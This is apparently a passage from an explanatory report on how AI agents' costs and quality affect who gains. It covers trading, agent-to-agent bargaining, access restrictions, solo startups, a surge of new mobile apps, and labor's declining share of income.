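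Repeating a task helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A programmer can run ten versions of a program through the same test and keep the one that passes. A trader has no such test, because the most profitable of ten agents may only be the luckiest. Paying for extra attempts should therefore help more in software than in trading. A better model also made no measurable difference in trading in the one direct comparison Barton and colleagues ran.

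Running agents in large numbers can be expensive. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand assistant agents on one job. If a thousand of them each read 200,000 tokens and wrote 10,000 at the standard price, the job would cost $2,000, more than a year of a $100-a-month subscription. Anthropic's subscribers can do some of this kind of work within their plan's limits.

### How far the free models trail

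Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without paying by the token. Since January 2026, the best ones have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in a test of understanding furniture assembly from photos. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

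These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

Users who get a better model late miss more of the profit when its advantage fades quickly. Suppose the advantage halves every 18 months, as in Meng and Chen's model of AI-driven trading. Someone who gets an equally good model four months late misses 14 percent of the total profit, and someone ten months late misses 32 percent. If the advantage halved every three months, they would miss 60 and 90 percent. Free models are therefore good enough for ordinary work and slow-moving opportunities, but much less useful for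 exploiting something everyone else is about to discover.

Running open models also costs money. One that fits on a home computer's graphics card reaches the level of the best closed models within about a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, but the larger ones need rented computers. Sharp and colleagues argue that once anyone can download the model, the scarce resources are computing power, engineering skill and experience in setting up agents, and well-funded operators have more of all three.

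### What money alone can't buy

A bigger budget does not buy access to every agent. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organizations it has approved for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. Fable 5.2 blocks many requests in those fields or passes them to weaker models. OpenAI has similar restricted models for both fields.

These rules depend on the type of work, not wealth, so a small hospital laboratory might get access that a hedge fund can't. Traders also lose little under them. On a test of scientific research, Mythos, the restricted model, scored 75.3 percent and Fable scored 74.6, so Mythos's advantage seems to lie mostly in the restricted subjects.

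The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released. Neither a trading firm nor a student can use these models, which narrows the gap between the two but leaves both behind the laboratories.

An agent that shops or negotiates for its user also needs access to online services, and many services don't want it there. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) list Amazon, WhatsApp and *The New York Times* among the companies whose terms restrict automated access, and describe a senior manager at X threatening to ban users who experiment with agents. In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, an American court granted a preliminary order that points toward requiring agents to have permission from the website as well as from the user. Sites may also slow agents down or show them less, often without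 telling anyone.

A better model won't solve this if the site can stop the agent through legal action. A large company can often negotiate access or pay for a data feed, while an individual has no one to negotiate with. Pattison and colleagues see this as a loss mainly for consumers, because agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants.

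### When agents bargain with each other

In a negotiation, an agent's quality matters only in comparison with the agent on the other side. Suppose a seller would accept $80 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price between the two leaves both better off, so the agents are bargaining over how to split the $20. If a better selling agent raises the price from $90 to $92, the seller gains $2 and the buyer loses $2.

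Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) by having AI agents negotiate for buyers and sellers of consumer products. More capable agents got better deals for their users, which Tomašev and colleagues also report in their review. Agents could also hurt their own side, for example by spending more than the buyer could afford. Later models may make fewer such mistakes, but the side with the stronger agent would still have an advantage.

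Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for agents that then bargained for them, and the results depended heavily on who had written the instructions. A bigger budget can buy a better model, but it doesn't necessarily make people better at telling the model what they want.

In 2026, Anthropic ran a small market in which Claude agents bargained to buy and sell its employees' belongings. People whose agents ran on the stronger model got better prices on average. Those with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair, so they apparently didn't notice their disadvantage. The stakes were low, and the participants were colleagues, who may have been less inclined to complain than strangers.

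A buyer with a weaker agent can easily miss the loss, because they see the price it agreed but not the price a better agent would have got. Suppose that prices for similar items typically vary by about 10 percent and that a stronger agent saves 2 percent. To detect the difference reliably, someone would need to compare about 400 deals made by each agent. A large retailer could reach that number in an afternoon, but a household might take decades, so companies will find out which agents get better prices and most of their customers never will.

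The break-even formula also applies to bargaining. Upgrading from a $20 to a $100 monthly subscription costs $960 a year, so to break even at a 2 percent saving, a household would need to spend $48,000 a year on things whose price its agent can negotiate. For a company with $50 million of negotiated sales, 2 percent is $1 million. The company can afford a much better agent than its customers can, even if none of them is poor.

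Competition limits what the better agent can take. If another shop sells the same bicycle for $85, even the most skilled seller's agent won't get $92 from a buyer whose agent has compared prices, which a cheap agent can do. Sharp and colleagues suggest that consumers' agents could also flag deceptive offers. A strong agent should therefore matter most where the weaker side has few alternatives, such as a tenant renewing a lease or a small supplier with one large customer.

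If agents negotiate as often as Tomašev and colleagues expect, a 2 percent disadvantage would apply to many small purchases that people now make at a fixed price.

### A guaranteed agent for everyone

One proposed remedy is to guarantee everyone an agent of reasonable quality. Sharp and colleagues discuss a version called universal basic agency, in which citizens are owed access to an agent as a matter of justice because agents help people pursue almost any goal. A government could run its own agent or subsidize private ones.

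Giving 10 million people a $20-a-month subscription would cost $2.4 billion a year. If the price of the same ability fell fivefold in a year, the next year's bill would be $480 million, but people would be using last year's agent. Keeping them on the newest agents would cost as much as before, and possibly more.

A baseline agent should work well for jobs where nobody is trying to beat it, such as filling in forms or finding benefits a family is entitled to. In a negotiation, its user could still lose to a company with a better agent. If having an agent makes it easier to accept a bad offer, the user might even do worse than by refusing to bargain.

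The guarantee could also create new problems. A single government supplier might make it hard for people to switch and leave rivals with few customers, which Sharp and colleagues warn could reinforce inequality. They also point out that governments have a mixed record of running digital services, and that failures would most hurt people with few other sources of help, because they would rely on their agents most.

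### Matching agents of similar ability

A marketplace could instead pair agents of similar strength or require both sides to use the same model. Unlike a guaranteed baseline, either rule would directly address the difference in quality between the two agents.

The rule would be hard to enforce, however. There is no accepted rating for negotiating ability, and Sharp and colleagues list direct contests between stronger and weaker agents among the research still needed. Two agents on the same model can also be very unequal if one has clear instructions and a record of what thousands of earlier customers paid, so the company could meet the rule and keep most of its advantage. Strict matching would also leave each buyer with fewer sellers to choose from, and that choice is often a buyer's best protection.

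A cap on how powerful an agent may be would avoid the need for ratings, but Sharp and colleagues note that it could hold back useful innovation. Any such rule is also hard to time, because nobody knows early on which differences will matter, and by the time that is clear, companies may have built their business around those differences.

Pattison and colleagues propose a lighter set of rules. Someone entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an agent instead. Websites should disclose how they treat agents and restrict them only as much as needed to prevent specific harms. Agents would have to declare what they are doing and for whom. These rules would let an individual's agent compare offers that it can't reach today, but they wouldn't make it better at bargaining. Unless the rules also limited the number of agents, a company could send a thousand under the same right of access.

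## Who is gaining outside financial markets?

Outside financial markets, one business can usually gain from an agent without another losing. But agents also make it cheaper to start a business, and the new businesses compete for the same customers. A small operator can therefore benefit from using agents and still earn little from its sales.

### More new businesses, few of them with staff

Americans filed a record 5.67 million business applications in 2025, according to Roam (2026), a software company quoting Census Bureau data. An application is a request for the tax number that a company needs to hire people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) reports 534,947 applications for September 2026, 13 percent above the 2025 monthly average.

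The bureau expects 29,022 of the September applicants, or 5.4 percent, to employ anyone within a year. The average since 2005 is 10.2 percent, according to Finder (2026). At the average rate, September's applications would produce about 54,600 employers.

Agents may be doing work that a new business's first employee used to do. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, thinks AI is helping people start businesses. But the surge in business applications began soon after 2019, before chatbots were common, and many applications may come from people with side jobs or plans they never carry out. The Richmond Fed (2026) notes that applications have historically risen and fallen with the number of new workplaces, so some of the increase probably reflects businesses that actually open.

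Startups show a clearer change around the time coding agents appeared. Carta, which keeps ownership records for young companies, found that 23.7 percent of new startups in 2019 had a single founder (*Solo Founders Report 2025*, 2025). That share grew by about 1.5 percentage points a year to reach 31 percent in 2024, then grew by about 5 points in one year to about 36 percent in 2025 (Carta, *Founder Ownership Report 2026*, 2026).

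Investors still prefer teams. Solo founders started 30 percent of new startups in 2024, but solo-led companies received 14.7 percent of the cash that startups raised that year by selling shares at a set price. Startups with solo founders also tend to hire their first employee earlier than others, so they aren't necessarily one-person companies.

Official data on what very small businesses earn arrive late. The Census Bureau counted about 30 million American businesses without employees in 2022, with total sales of roughly $1.7 trillion, or an average of less than $60,000 each before expenses. These figures predate coding agents, so they can serve only as a baseline for measuring the agents' effect.

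### Small firms' use of AI

Large firms are about twice as likely as the smallest ones to use AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it in spring 2026, compared with less than 20 percent of firms with four or fewer. Between December and May, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but not measurably among smaller ones. *AI adoption by firm size* (Poleg, 2026) shows a similar gap in August.

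A lower adoption rate among small firms doesn't mean that their employees use AI less. A firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI, so a large firm has more chances to count. Suppose each employee independently has a 5 percent chance of bringing AI into the firm. About 19 percent of four-person firms would then use it, and so would practically every 250-person firm. The real adoption rate among large firms is far lower.

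Many employees also seem to use AI at firms that don't report using it. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for work, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). At about the same time, the firms that reported using AI employed 32 percent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Most of these firms used it in three or fewer areas of the business, such as sales or finance.

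In Firooz, Leduc and Liu's model, small firms should already be regaining market share at this level of adoption, but by August the smallest firms had not begun to catch up in their use of AI. The model may be wrong about the timing, or about how much firms with few customers gain from cheaper tools.

### What earlier AI did for large firms

The best evidence on gains by firm size predates generative AI. Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson used résumés to measure how many AI specialists American companies employed between 2010 and 2018. In their 2024 study, companies that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by developing new products. Most of this growth went to larger companies, and industries that invested more became more concentrated.

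Growing companies can afford more AI specialists, so growth could be causing the hiring rather than the reverse. Babina and her coauthors tested this by comparing companies according to their links with universities that trained AI graduates, and the result held. But a company in 2015 had to hire those specialists, while a small firm today can rent an agent. The small firm still lacks the large firm's data and customers.

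Sales were already moving toward large firms before cheap AI agents arrived. David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen called the winners "superstar firms" in a 2020 study. In the average American retail industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 15 percent in 1982 to 30 percent in 2012. One explanation is that customers can now compare sellers easily, so a slightly better or cheaper seller wins far more customers.

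Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest 1 percent of American corporations held about 70 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent in the 2010s. Assets became more concentrated even though computers and many other tools became cheap for small firms over that period.

### A flood of mobile apps

Mobile apps are a good test of what happens when agents make a product cheap to produce, because app stores record when each app appears and how many people rate or download it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. Use did not rise with them, as the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months was about the same in 2025 as in 2024.

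*The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that the number of new App Store apps fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30 percent in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 235,800 new apps, up 84 percent from a year earlier. At that pace, the 2026 total would exceed the 2016 total. TechSpot (2026) reported that App Store downloads had grown by only 2 percent so far in 2026.

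| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New iOS apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months | 79% | 86% |
| New subscription apps earning $1,000 a month within two years | 19% | 17% |
| New subscription apps earning $10,000 a month within two years | 5.3% | 4.6% |

The first row compares January 2025 with about a year later. The other two compare successive yearly editions of *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026) from RevenueCat, which sells subscription management software.

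The number of successful apps can rise even as the success rate falls, if developers release many more apps. If 40,000 new apps a month became 80,000, the number with at least 10 ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. More developers probably found a small audience, but the total audience stayed the same, so the average successful app attracted fewer people. Demirer and colleagues conclude that consumers gained little from the extra apps.

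The typical seller earns very little. RevenueCat's median app made about $72 a month one year after launch, or $864 a year. If the store takes 15 percent and the developer pays $99 for Apple's developer program and $240 for an AI subscription, about $395 is left. The top quarter of apps made at least $429 a month and the top tenth at least $2,574. These figures overstate typical earnings because RevenueCat counts only apps that have subscription revenue and reach a minimum size.

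It's unclear whether the flood has reduced the median. In an earlier RevenueCat edition, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the median was less than $50 a month, but the sample was about a quarter as large. The success rates in the table are mostly for apps that launched before the flood peaked, so they may fall further.

Older apps still earn most subscription revenue. In January 2026, apps launched before 2020 earned 69 percent of it, and those launched since the start of 2025 earned 3 percent. Monthly launches of subscription apps rose from about 2,000 to 14,700 over four years, but few newcomers became large in that time.

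The top 1 percent of apps took 92.2 percent of in-app revenue in 2025, or $154 billion, and the other 99 percent shared $13.1 billion, according to GameDev Reports' *Sensor Tower* (2026). Agents did not create this gap. The share earned outside the top 1 percent has barely changed in four years among non-game apps, and among games it has grown every year, to 7.5 percent. The top 1 percent also includes more apps as the total grows.

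Other flooded markets have turned out differently. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but readers gained from having many more niche titles. Goldberg and Lam found that new supply displaced existing sellers on a stock image marketplace.

### Why 17 times the code produced 30 percent more releases

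Demirer and colleagues also studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted autocomplete, a coding agent that works alongside the developer, and one that works alone wrote about 17 times as much code. They worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases (finished versions for other people to use).

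Code has to pass through several steps before release, and people do part of the work at each one. The researchers fitted a formula to this process, which with their estimates is

output of a step = (0.75 × output of the previous step^−3 + 0.25 × human effort^−3)^(−1/3).

Every quantity is set to 1 before AI. If the amount of code triples and human effort stays the same, output at the next step rises by 53 percent, to 1.53. Putting 1.53 back into the formula gives a 30 percent rise at the step after that. The rises at the remaining steps are 19 percent, 13 percent and, for releases, 9 percent. Even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10 percent.

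The measured increase was larger because agents also help with later steps, such as submitting changes for review. As agents take over more of those steps, releases should increase faster, adding even more apps to stores where the number of users is hardly growing.

### Finding customers

Once anyone can make an app, the main problem is getting people to notice it. Developers often advertise, and the most they can afford to pay depends on what a download is worth to them. For the median North American developer in RevenueCat's data, 2.6 percent of downloads lead to a paid subscription within 35 days, and a paying customer brings in about $32 in the first year, so a download is worth about 83 cents. If a developer in the top quarter turns 5.6 percent of downloads into subscriptions at the same $32, each download is worth $1.79, and that developer can pay twice as much as the median developer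 for the same advertisement and still profit.

Jacob Eiting, RevenueCat's chief executive, expects the glut of apps to make customers more expensive to win. Some of the newcomers' money would then go to advertising companies. Google's AdMob and its rival AppLovin together have about 60 percent of the market for advertising inside mobile games.

Known brands may also benefit if people distrust new apps. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, has warned that the surge could help criminals get malicious software past Apple's checks. Careful users would then have good reason to choose an app with many ratings over a better one with few.

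### What reaches the suppliers

The new apps that have grown quickly include the AI companies' own. Consumers spent $167 billion in apps in 2025, about $16 billion more than in 2024, according to Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026). Generative AI apps contributed $3.5 billion of that growth, more than any other kind of app, and ChatGPT passed $1 billion in yearly in-app revenue. AI apps led growth again in the second quarter of 2026, while spending on games fell by 4.5 percent, according to 9to5Mac's *Non-gaming apps drove mobile spending growth in Q2 as games fell 4.5%* (2026).

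General assistants also take business from smaller tools. Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026) reports that US revenue from productivity apps roughly doubled because of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and that these assistants squeezed specialized products such as the writing checker Grammarly. Someone who can ask an assistant to correct an email has less reason to pay for a separate app.

Only about 3 percent of American consumers were paying for AI themselves in early 2026, although that share had doubled in a year. App developers also pay AI companies. Phil Carter, a consultant who contributed to the RevenueCat report, notes that serving one more subscriber used to cost almost nothing, but developers whose apps are built on a language model pay for each use. Apple (2026) says it lets developers use the model on its customers' devices for free, which removes this cost for simple features.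 Apps built around AI earn 41 percent more from each paying customer than other apps, but they lose subscribers 30 percent faster.

AI companies have to pay for chips, electricity and the training of new models out of their revenue, and OpenAI lost money in 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia earned a profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, mostly by selling chips for data centers. That profit is more than five times the 2025 revenue of the bottom 99 percent of apps. Nvidia's customers were preparing for every use of AI, so its profit reflects their expectations more than what agents have earned for anyone.

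App stores have traditionally collected a commission of 15 to 30 percent. Even at 15 percent, the commission on $167 billion in spending would be about $25 billion, nearly twice the combined revenue of the bottom 99 percent of apps. But the stores earn more only when people spend more, so even a large number of unused apps brings in little. Apple's growth in services revenue slowed in 2026, which the company attributed partly to weaker game sales and new rules for the App Store.

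### What reaches customers

App subscriptions show little sign of getting cheaper so far. RevenueCat (2025) found that median prices were flat in 2024 and that the most expensive apps had raised theirs slightly. Between that edition and the next, a typical customer's first-year spending rose from $8.08 to $10.69 at low-priced apps and from $55.21 to $62.19 at high-priced ones. The mix of apps changed between editions, so this is weak evidence that prices rose, but it doesn't suggest that competition is pushing them down.

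Customers may gain more by making software themselves. Suppose a shopkeeper pays $20 a month for a program that tracks stock, and an agent builds a replacement that runs at almost no cost. The shopkeeper saves about $240 a year, and the old supplier loses that revenue. Demirer and colleagues' app store data leave out programs like this one, as well as software that companies build for internal use. The flat usage figures for new apps therefore exclude some of the benefit, and possibly most of it.

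People also gain from assistants they use for free, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate of chatbots' value to Americans is much larger than what consumers pay for them. These gains don't appear in national income, because nobody is paid for them.

### Labor's share of income

National statistics show workers receiving a shrinking share of income. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929.

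Agents can't explain most of the decline. The share was about 56 percent in 2000, and most of the fall since then came before ChatGPT's release. Fewer than one in five firms used AI in early 2026, and two thirds of those that did told the Census Bureau that it only helped with workers' tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

The growth of superstar firms can reduce labor's share of income without any company paying its own workers a smaller part of its income. Suppose two firms each earn half of an industry's income, and one pays 70 percent of it to workers while the other pays 40 percent. Labor's share is 55 percent. If the second firm grows until it earns 70 percent of the total, labor's share falls to 49 percent. Autor and his coauthors found that this kind of shift accounted for much of the earlier decline. AI could have the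 same effect if it mainly helps large firms with few workers relative to their sales, but separating that effect from the older trend would require data on individual firms.

The AI boom also affects labor's measured share of income in ways that have little to do with agents replacing people. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, and AI chips lose value quickly, so a company that spends heavily on them can reduce labor's share before it makes any profit.

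Solo founders also lower labor's share of income. A designer who leaves a $100,000 job to earn the same amount alone moves $100,000 from employee pay to business income, without changing total income. Gross domestic income is above $30 trillion, so lowering labor's share by one percentage point would take more than 3 million such moves. The recent rise in solo businesses is probably too small to explain much of the decline, but if agents lead millions of people to work for themselves, labor's share will fall even if they earn as much as before.
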